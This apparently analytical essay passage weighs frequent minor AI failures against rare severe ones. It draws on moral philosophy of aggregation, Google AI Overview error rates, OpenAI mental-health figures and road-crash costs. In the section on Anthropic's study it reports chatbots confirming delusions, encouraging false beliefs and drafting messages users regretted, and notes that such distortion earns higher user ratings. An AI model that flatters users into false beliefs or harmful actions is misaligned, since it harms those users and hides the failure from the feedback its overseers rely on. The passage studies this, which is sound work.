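Norcross (1998) uses risk to compare minor harms with deaths in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would be expected to die. But most people would run that risk to avoid a day-long headache. Someone who accepts both judgements seems committed to saying that five million such headaches are worse than one death. A critic can accept both and still refuse to combine them, because choosing a small risk for oneself is different from choosing a death for someone else.

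### Harms too small to notice

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) defends counting harms that nobody can perceive. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses leave the victims in agony. If imperceptible effects never mattered, none of the torturers would have done anything wrong. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

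The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a similar puzzle about one person, which Norcross discusses. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always moves up. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross argues that some of the steps must make him worse off even though he can't tell, since he goes from not screaming at 0 to screaming at 1,000.

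In both cases the small harms accumulate in the same person, who ends up in severe pain. A billion people losing ten seconds each is different, because no one loses more than that. Parfit's example shows that a small contribution to a large harm matters, but not that unnoticed losses spread over separate people add up to anything like a death. An AI tool that wastes ten seconds of the same worker's time 300 times is closer to Parfit's case if it does so every day, since that worker loses 50 minutes a day.

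### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example supports preventing one large harm over many small ones. In Steuwer's retelling (*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, 2021), a worker named Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup football match for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. Almost everyone thinks the station should save Jones, however many people are watching.

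Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains why. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to severe pain, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, which is a much weaker complaint. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, so nobody can object to it.

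Counting complaints only one at a time is difficult to defend because numbers sometimes clearly matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case from John Taurek, in which the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one swimmer on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have the same complaint against drowning, so if complaints count only one at a time, the lifeguard may as well toss a coin. Contractualists reply that one of the five cancels out the lone swimmer, leaving four people whose claims nothing outweighs.

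This reply works only when the harms are equal. Parfit imagined a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. The lone sufferer has the strongest complaint, but it is hard to believe that a million people should suffer for nearly a hundred years to spare that person one extra day.

Scanlon therefore let the number of people on each side count when the harms are close enough in severity. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) quotes him as writing that a lesser harm may be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, in which case the numbers matter. If it isn't relevant, the greater harm always takes priority.

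### Counting only harms that come close

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed this idea into a fuller theory called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". In this theory, everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. One then adds up the claims that count and helps the group whose claims have the larger total.

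Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims count by asking how much people may favour themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on preventing it, even if the same money would save a stranger's life. Claims to avoid paraplegia therefore count when weighed against a claim to be saved from death, and preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving a life. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so preventing any number of headaches cannot take priority over saving a life.

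Many people think that enough moderate harms can outweigh a severe one, but that no number of minor harms can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9% thought that some number of cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, should take priority over one life. Another 4.1% thought that enough of either should take priority, and 31.2% thought that no number of either should. People interested in the question were probably more likely to answer.

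A survey of 827 people, designed to represent the US population, found less support. Respondents chose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing a larger number of people of something milder. Voorhoeve estimates from the results that 19.5% would let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the ten cases of quadriplegia, but would not let any number of cases of a paralysed foot do so. Since a paralysed foot is much worse than a headache, this estimate probably understates support for the view. The survey also doesn't show whether those people have seen something important or merely find large numbers hard to imagine.

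Tomlin's main objection is that the theory fails when people within each group have different amounts at stake. Suppose that a severe impairment is relevant to death, and a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. Suppose also that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. If you can save either group A, one dying person, or group B, ten people facing severe impairment, you should save B.

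If the same number of people facing mild impairment are added to each group, the new claims in A count, because they compete with severe impairments, but those in B do not, because they compete with a death. If enough people are added, you should now save A, although both groups have gained the same claims.

Comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side doesn't help, because adding a dying person to a group can then become a reason not to save that group. Suppose group A is 1,000 people facing mild impairment, group B is ten people facing severe impairment, and you should save A. If a dying person joins A, the mild impairments no longer count compared with death, so under this rule you should save B.

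This objection matters in practice because real groups are nearly always mixed. A fix to a chatbot might save many people a few minutes, save some people money and prevent an occasional death.

Limited aggregation also makes a harm's weight depend on which harm it is compared with. On Voorhoeve's view, a million minor ailments can take priority over a thousand moderate ones, and a thousand moderate ones over a death, but the million minor ailments cannot take priority over the death. The formula for aggregate harm cannot produce this pattern with any fixed set of severity weights.

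However, Scanlon and Voorhoeve are concerned with whom people ought to help. Voorhoeve points out that someone can consistently believe that curing many small ailments would do more good in total and that we should still save the life instead. Someone could therefore accept that minor failures cause most of the total harm from AI but deny that preventing them should come first. Others, including the philosopher Larry Temkin, apply limited aggregation to judgments of how bad outcomes are, which would also cast doubt on the claim that minor failures cause most of the harm.

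### Small risks of death

In all these examples, both the small harm and the large one are certain to happen. Risk makes the comparison harder, because when many people each face a tiny chance of death, the burden on each is small beforehand, but some of them eventually die.

Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, imagines a disease that gives each of 300 million people a 2-in-10-million chance of dying. Halving that risk would prevent 30 expected deaths. Yet each person's risk would fall by only 1 in 10 million, about the risk an average American takes on an average car journey. If people will take that risk to drive to buy a cupcake, they could reasonably give up the reduction so that doctors could save someone who is already dying.

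The ethicist Tony Hope objected to this reasoning with a story about a trapped miner. If 100 people join the rescue, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. If 100,000 join, each has only a 1-in-10,000 chance. Every rescuer would prefer the larger party, but about ten of them would die to save one miner. Kelleher notes that the comparison is imperfect because Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, while a government that pays for kidney dialysis instead of cholesterol drugs leaves the patients who would have received the drugs with the risk they already had.

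Another defense of rescue is that people in greater danger have stronger claims. The bioethicist Norman Daniels imagined a case in which Alice will die unless she receives all five tablets of a medicine. Five other people each have a 1-in-5 chance of dying, and one tablet each would eliminate that risk. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels would give the tablets to Alice because she is worse off. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that if one of the five is going to die, that person will eventually be as badly off as Alice.

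Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice has the stronger claim, but doubts that this settles what to do. Suppose an automated gun is about to shoot the only person tied up in front of it. Another gun is about to pick one of 1,000 people at random and shoot that person. There is time to stop only one gun. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other, even though the first person faces certain death and each of the 1,000 faces only a 1-in-1,000 chance. If that is right, comparing people one at a time is a mistake when small risks will lead to deaths, and preventing more deaths should take priority over rescuing fewer people. Kelleher admits that this rests largely on an intuition about one case.

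Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the event. Steuwer discusses a case from Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause one man, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg or expose 40 million Californians to a hazard that will kill exactly one of them. Beforehand, each Californian can complain only of a 1-in-40-million risk of death, which seems weaker than Johnson's complaint, but afterwards one of them will have been killed.

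Steuwer's answer depends on whether the victim is already determined. If one Californian has a gene that makes the hazard fatal, that person is certain to die if exposed and so has a full complaint against the exposure, even though nobody knows who it is. If a truly random process determines who dies, each person faces only a tiny risk in advance, and the government may expose the Californians. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both cases, and it is hard to see why a random death should matter less to the person who dies.

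If everything is judged afterwards, anyone killed in a road accident would have a strong complaint against allowing driving at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Judging beforehand avoids this complaint from people who benefit from cars, but not from someone who bears the risk and gets nothing for it. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) finds that judging beforehand explains many intuitions about public health, though perhaps not all.

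### Which AI harms each view adds up

How much weight an AI failure deserves depends heavily on whether it causes a small harm to each person or gives each person a small chance of a large one. A search error that delays everyone by ten seconds is the first kind. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is the second kind. If most readers ignore the answer but one in ten million follows it and dies, the failure is severe even though the risk to each reader is slight.

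| View | Lost minutes, against a death | Serious financial loss or disability, against a death | Tiny risks of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross) | Add up | Add up | Count as expected deaths |
| One-by-one comparison | Never outweigh it | Do not outweigh it | Depends on whether one judges before or after the event |
| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve) | Never outweigh it | Add up if serious enough | Not settled by the basic theory |

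On Norcross's view, it makes sense to ask whether 4 million people losing ten minutes each is as bad as a death, and better data on time and money could answer the question. On Voorhoeve's view, those people's claims count against other modest harms, but not against a death. Someone deciding which of two search errors to fix should consider how many people each affects, but should not delay a fix that would save a life in order to save other people a few minutes each.

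Limited aggregation gives much more importance to harms in the middle of the range. Vei and colleagues mention a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. A person could reasonably spend their savings to avoid a ruinous false accusation rather than to save a stranger's life, so Voorhoeve's test would probably allow such harms to be added together and weighed against deaths. The strongest case for giving frequent failures priority may therefore come from errors that make people lose their income, home or health, which are much rarer than wrong dates in search results but much more common than deaths.

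## What error rates at deployment scale show about harm

Companies and researchers now measure how often some AI products fail in everyday use or similar conditions. These rates imply enormous numbers of failures, and those totals are the most widely quoted evidence that small failures matter. But there is much less evidence about what happens to people after a failure.

### How many of Google's summaries are wrong

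In April 2026 the New York Times reported that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate combines Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year with tests by the start-up Oumi, in which the overviews were 85% accurate in October 2025 and 91% accurate in February 2026.

Google handles five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an AI Overview and 10% of the overviews were wrong, Google would give 57 million wrong answers an hour. But some searches produce only links. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of all searches produce an overview and that 9% of overviews are wrong.

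| Searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 57 million | 1.37 billion |
| All | 9% | 51 million | 1.23 billion |
| Half | 9% | 26 million | 616 million |

All three totals fit the phrase "tens of millions an hour". Some other published figures differ only because writers used units carelessly. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports millions of wrong answers a day at the top and tens of millions an hour further down, but even 10 million an hour is 240 million a day.

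The figure of one half is an assumption. Oumi's test can't provide a measurement because its software waited and tried again when a search produced no overview (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*).

The error rate is also less certain than it looks. Oumi started with 4,326 questions, but its published breakdown for February covers only 1,609 of them. It left out overviews whose citations it could not trace to an exact passage on a web page. About 137 of the 1,609 overviews, or 8.5%, gave a wrong answer. The sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, but the omitted overviews may have had a higher or lower error rate.

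Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds for 158 questions. On these, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, compared with headline rates of 15% and 9%. An error rate of 6% on half of all searches would mean about 17 million wrong answers an hour.

### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a test built by OpenAI. Google objected that some of the test's official answers are wrong, that Oumi used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

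Wrong official answers in SimpleQA could account for much of the measured error rate. Google prefers its own corrected test, which has about a quarter of the SimpleQA questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two tests differ by no more than about three percentage points. Although that gap is small relative to a score of 91%, it is a third of a 9% error rate. If faulty official answers accounted for all three points, the true error rate would be 6%.

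The use of an AI grader is a weaker objection. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5, had the official answer in front of it, and comparing two answers is easier than finding the right one. Oumi also checked a small sample of the gradings by hand. Google's objection would be more worrying for Oumi's other result, that 52% of the overviews gave the right answer but also made at least one claim that their sources did not support. Judging whether a web page supports a claim takes more interpretation, and Oumi used its own unreleased model for it. (Oumi sells tools for building such models, so it gains from publicity about errors, just as Google gains from playing them down.)

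Google's strongest point is that the questions are not typical. According to Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the question writers kept only questions that at least one of two older OpenAI models had answered wrongly. The error rate is therefore probably higher than it would be for ordinary searches, many of which are much easier.

But the test also leaves out some difficult searches, because every question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. That rules out asking whether a bakery is about to close, which Google got wrong for one in Ontario, and most questions about what to do about chest pain. And Oumi marked only the answer to the question, so an overview could pass while making other mistakes. For example, when asked about the late Dick Drago, Google correctly gave his age when he died but gave the wrong date of death.

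Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint about atypical questions was "somewhat valid", but that outside tests are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest. Google could largely settle the matter by letting independent researchers test a random sample of real searches.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

A wrong overview harms a searcher only if they read it, believe it and act on it in a way that hurts them. This counts as net harm only if an ordinary search would have served them better.

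Chandler takes a 2025 Pew Research Center study as a sign that few people verify what they read. In the study, people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

However, a click is a poor measure of doubt. Stephen Punwasi realised something was wrong with the answer about Hulk Hogan because of a headline just below it, which he could read without clicking. Other people may not click because they don't care much about the answer. And the searches that bring up a summary may be ones where people would have clicked less even without one.

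Sap's team tested trust more directly by showing people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. When those words expressed certainty, nearly 90% of people relied on the reply, and when they expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. So the wording of wrong answers may matter as much as their frequency. But these people had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, and they might be more careful about medicine or money.

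People probably also check answers less often when a system is more accurate. The Decoder suggests that 90% accuracy is enough for most people to stop visiting the underlying websites. If so, a lower error rate could make each remaining error more harmful. Suppose the error rate fell from 15% to 9%, but the share of wrong answers that people believed rose from a third to 60%. The share of searches that leave someone with a false belief would then rise from 5% to 5.4%.

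Oumi's study has no data on whether people acted on the errors or how doing so harmed them. Many of the published examples look harmless. For instance, Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and few people would lose anything by believing it. Sap is more worried about health searches, but says they are hard to study without knowing what people type into Google.

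The same examples show why it is unclear whether Google's AI answers mislead people more than ordinary search would. One of the pages that Google cited about the Marley museum was a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987, so someone reading the sources might have made the same mistake. But when Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's own website, which listed him. A searcher who opened that page would have found the right answer.

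The next table shows how much the missing evidence matters. Apart from the number of searches and the 9%, the figures are guesses.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per year | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Searches with an overview | 25% | 50% |
| Overviews that are wrong | 3% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that people believe | 10% | 50% |
| False beliefs that lead to a loss | 1% | 10% |
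| Average loss | $1 | $5 |
| Total loss per year | $37.5 million | $56 billion |

The high total is 1,500 times the low one. Disagreement about how many wrong answers Google gives accounts for only a factor of six. The remaining factor of 250 comes from disagreement about what happens after a wrong answer, so a more accurate count of errors would do little to narrow the range.

A few very bad outcomes could also outweigh everything in the table. If one in every billion wrong answers led to a death, 225 billion wrong answers a year would mean 225 deaths. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $13.2 million per death, which would make the loss about $3 billion, or 80 times the entire low guess. Nobody knows whether the real rate is close to one in a billion, and a test of 1,609 answers could not detect a rate that low. So most of the harm might come from a tiny number of severe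 cases even for search errors, which look like the clearest example of frequent, minor failure.

### Grading conversations by severity

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also grades how serious each problem could be. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic.

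They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs (reality distortion), lead them to adopt moral judgements that are not really their own (value judgement distortion), or get them to act against their own values (action distortion). A chat transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards, so in most of the study they measured "potential", meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects.

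A small AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, while confirming someone's belief that the government is plotting against them is severe.

The team checked the model's ratings against human ratings of 50 conversations. Each conversation had seven ratings, one for each of the three kinds of distortion and four for warning signs such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. The model matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time.

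Anthropic has published rates for every level. Converted to cases per 100,000 conversations, they are roughly as follows.

| Potential | Reality distortion | Value judgement distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,670 | 1,430 | 2,130 |
| Moderate | 410 | 480 | 880 |
| Severe | 76 | 48 | 17 |

Across the three kinds, 73% of ratings are mild, 25% moderate and 2% severe. (Some conversations count more than once because they received ratings for several kinds.) Mild cases would cause most of the harm if every rating stood for the same amount, but a confirmed delusion is more harmful than a mistaken statistic, and the mild cases' share of the harm falls quickly as that difference grows.

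| Relative harm of a mild, moderate and severe case | Mild share | Moderate share | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 3% | 11% | 86% |

The weights are illustrative, but 100 is not an extreme value for a severe case, because many mild cases probably do no harm. In one example of mild action distortion, a person asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision themselves. It is hard to call an answer to that question a failure. If nine in ten mild cases are harmless, a severe case that is ten times as bad as a harmful mild one is 100 times as bad as the average mild one.

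If mild, moderate and severe cases are given weights of 1, 10 and 100, moderate cases account for more harm than either of the other groups. They include conversations in which Claude encouraged a false belief without confirming an outright delusion, or in which people repeatedly asked it what to do about important decisions. People debating trivial errors and disasters can easily overlook them.

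The count of mild cases is also the least reliable. Roughly 78,000 of the 110,000 conversations that passed the first filter had no reality distortion, and about 25,000 were rated mild. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of the harmless conversations as mild, those errors would make up nearly a third of the mild cases. But the first filter removed a larger share of mild cases than of serious ones, so the true number could also be higher. In a check on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the filter removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

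The ratings also do not cover every kind of mistake. The instructions to the model exclude wrong calculations and faulty code from reality distortion, and the first filter removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims. The study therefore cannot show what share of all Claude's failures are severe.

### Which topics the flagged conversations come from

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. Anthropic's chart shows somewhat higher rates for the personal topics, including about 9.5% for relationships, and a rate close to zero for software.

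Software development came up in about 40% of conversations, and relationships in fewer than about 8%. Even so, software supplies very few cases, because a rate of 0.1% would produce only 40 per 100,000 conversations. Relationships, at a rate of 8%, would produce 320 per 100,000 if they made up 4% of conversations, and 640 if they made up 8%.

Only about 1.2% of conversations about business and finance had moderate or severe potential, but these topics came up in about 26% of all conversations. That gives roughly 310 cases per 100,000 conversations, or between a sixth and a third of all cases. Education and career came up in 38% of conversations and had a rate below 1%, so they could account for as many as 380 cases per 100,000. The prevention paradox therefore fails for software but may hold for the other low-rate topics taken together. Safeguards that covered only conversations about relationships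 and health could miss a large share of the cases.

The team counted conversations rather than people. A single user who talks to Claude every night about being followed could account for dozens of severe cases, while thousands of others account for one mild case each. The harm might then be concentrated in fewer people than it appears from these figures.

### When people acted on what Claude told them

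Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualised" distortion, where the conversation contains signs that the person adopted a false belief or did something they regretted. They found actualised distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations and of action in 0.018%. They detected none of value judgements.

The team looked for actualised reality distortion in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Of about 7,200 such conversations, about 720 (0.048% of all 1.5 million) showed signs of actualised distortion, or roughly one in ten. For action distortion, the figure was about one in 50. Because the 0.048% covers moderate cases too, comparing it with the 0.076% of conversations that had severe potential for reality distortion doesn't show that most severe cases end badly.

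The total counts each case once, although some of the losses are small and others could change a life. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe in conspiracies, surveillance or the hidden feelings of someone they loved. Some cancelled subscriptions, while others ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or got into legal trouble. In another group, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it immediately.

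The true rates may be higher, since a person who follows bad advice and regrets it has little reason to tell the chatbot. They may also be lower, since the team tested its method for detecting actualised distortion on only a handful of positive examples, and a remark such as "you've opened my eyes" shows agreement rather than harm. Some people who believed that their relatives were plotting against them would have confronted those relatives even without Claude. Anthropic accepts that the data cannot directly confirm harm.

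Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude, about 76,000 of these would have severe potential for reality distortion. If one in ten of those led to an actual false belief or a damaging action, at most 7,600 people a day would be affected. Both figures depend on a different chatbot, with different users, behaving like Claude.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

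Sharma and colleagues tested whether users report the failures that hurt them, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

People who had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways they regretted gave lower ratings. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Users can likewise complain about an ordinary factual error only after they notice it. Product teams that rely on complaints will therefore tend to fix errors that users can see, such as code that doesn't run, and may miss those that misinform users but leave them satisfied.

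Ratings also influence how companies train their models, because developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use it to steer the chatbot. Sharma's team tested one such model from Anthropic on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into distortion. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make distorting answers much more or less common.

In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could have happened without Claude getting worse. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer of them to report, so other problems make up a larger share of the reports. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters with a chatbot. The team could not separate these explanations.

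### Signs of distress are not harms

About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues treat vulnerability as a factor that may make distortion more likely, not as a harm Claude caused. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's figures on mental health.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap.

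None of these figures counts the people ChatGPT harmed. Many people think about suicide, and some of them use ChatGPT. If two chatbots had the same users, the share showing signs of suicidal planning could be 0.15% for both, even if one persuaded every suicidal user to call a crisis line and the other encouraged suicide. Attachment is a less clear case because the product may have caused it, but that figure also does not show whether people are worse off.

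Some of the people counted in the figures may not be in distress. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,000 in a million users are in danger, and a test detects 900 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 people who are not in danger, more than half of all the people it flags.

Estimating how much ChatGPT harms people in distress requires knowing how often it responds badly to them. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it gave no absolute rate for real conversations. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, 91% of the updated model's responses met the standards, compared with 77% before the update.

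OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to get wrong, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would not show that ChatGPT fails more than 100,000 suicidal users a week. Whether a response is bad is also partly a matter of judgement, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

By July 2026 OpenAI was publishing something closer to a failure rate. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, the company had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and used an automatic grader to look for replies that broke its rules. It predicted that about 0.02% of replies would break the rules on mental health, down from 0.03% for the previous model. Counting bad replies is an improvement on counting distressed users, but it still does not show how many of those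 replies made anyone worse off, or how many people would have got worse advice elsewhere.

### Factual errors in ordinary chatbot use

Error rates are much higher on harder tests than in ordinary use, as Google complained. OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions in SimpleQA, the test that Oumi used. A newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was wrong 26% of the time, mainly because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

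OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates from real ChatGPT conversations in which the models could search the web. GPT-4o, an older model, made at least one major false claim in 20.6% of its responses, compared with 11.6% for the fast version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for the version that reasons before answering.

Later figures come from prompts designed to resemble real conversations. AIgazine reports that 5.8% of responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking contained a major error, compared with 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking had scored 4.8% in the earlier test, while its share of false claims fell from 4.5% in that test to 1.1% in this one. The choice of prompts and how claims are counted can evidently affect the results more than the difference between two generations of models, so a trend pieced together from different reports would be unreliable.

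OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). The reduction was 37.3% on difficult conversations that had already led to complaints about factual errors. If errors in everyday use also fall more on high-stakes questions than on others, harm could fall faster than the overall error rate. But a percentage reduction doesn't show how many errors remain.

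Major factual errors appeared in about 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses, while OpenAI predicted that 0.02% of GPT-5.6's replies would break its rules on mental health. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the factual errors are about 290 times as common. They cause more total harm only if the average reply that breaks the mental health rules is less than about 290 times as harmful as the average major factual error.

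A factual error that wastes a few minutes might cost $1, and many cost nothing because the user notices them. At $1 per error, bad replies to people in a mental health crisis would do more total harm if they cost more than $290 each on average. With each death valued at $13.2 million, one additional death per 45,000 such replies would be enough. Major factual errors, such as a wrong drug dose, can also kill, and a similarly small risk of death would raise their average cost well above $1.

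## Harm by severity in automated driving and medical AI

Road safety researchers and doctors have long-established scales for how badly an event harms someone, which error counts for search engines and chatbots lack. Driving also has good exposure data, because governments and some companies record miles driven. Medicine has much less evidence about what happens to patients after an AI system makes a mistake.

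### What road crashes cost

Nearly all the evidence on crash costs concerns human drivers, but the cost of a given injury doesn't depend on whether a person or an automated system was driving. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of all US road crashes in 2019 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The crashes killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles.

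The economic cost of the crashes was $340 billion, which covers repairs, medical care, lost paid work and housework, legal and insurance costs, and delays to other traffic. A broader measure adds lost quality of life, which includes the years that victims would have lived as well as pain and disability, and brings the total to $1.37 trillion. Lost quality of life was valued using the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, then $10.9 million, with a smaller value for each non-fatal injury according to its severity.

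Severity here means a person's worst injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal) and mainly reflects the threat to life.

| Outcome | Number in 2019 | Share of economic cost | Share with quality of life included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle damaged, nobody hurt | 19.3 million vehicles | 29.8% | 7.4% |
| Unhurt person in an injury crash | 4.5 million people | 4.3% | 1.1% |
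| Minor injury | 3.9 million people | 22.1% | 17.2% |
| Moderate injury | 427,000 people | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Serious to critical injury | 168,000 people | 17.6% | 29.4% |
| Death | 36,500 people | 17.3% | 30.1% |

Minor harm (the first three rows) accounts for 56% of the economic cost. When quality of life is also counted, its share falls to 26%, which is less than the share due to deaths.

Whether deaths or vehicles damaged in injury-free crashes cost more in total depends on whether the measure includes quality of life. For every death in 2019, 528 vehicles were damaged in crashes that hurt nobody. In economic terms, a death costs 306 times as much as one of those vehicles, so the vehicles cost more in total. With quality of life included, a death costs 2,144 times as much, so the deaths cost more.

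The broader measure fits the thesis better because harm includes loss of life and health as well as money. Economic cost measures a death mainly by the work the person would have done, so a pensioner's death counts as a smaller loss than a young worker's.

The broader measure is also less certain. Estimates of the value of a statistical life range from a few million dollars to more than $30 million. Blincoe and colleagues therefore tried values 40% lower and 40% higher, which gave totals of $869 billion and $1.76 trillion. If the values for injuries change in proportion, minor harm accounts for between about 23% and 31% of the total. It would account for half only if lost quality of life were worth about 6% of what they assumed.

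The result would also hold even with a large error in the value of a minor injury, unlike in the dispute about low-risk gamblers. Blincoe and colleagues put the average loss of quality of life from a minor injury at $41,112, and this figure would have to be about five times as high for minor harm to reach half of the total. If moderate injuries also count as minor harm, minor harm's share rises to about 40%, which is still less than half.

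Moderate to critical injuries make up 44% of the harm, more than either deaths or minor harm. The injury scale may understate their importance, because some injuries that pose little threat to life, such as leg injuries, can disable people for years.

Crashes also delay many other people by a small amount each. The resulting congestion costs $36 billion in lost time, wasted fuel and pollution, which is 11% of the economic cost of crashes but less than 3% of the broader total.

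Drivers don't report to the police roughly 60% of crashes that only damage vehicles, or 32% of those that injure someone. Blincoe and colleagues added estimates for these unreported crashes, which make up more than half of all crashes but account for only 13% of the harm on the broader measure.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes their crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas.

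| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate.

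The figure for serious crashes is based on very few crashes. The published numbers imply that the automated cars had about three, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could produce a count of three even if the cars' true rate implied nine, but nine would still be about 85% fewer than 58.

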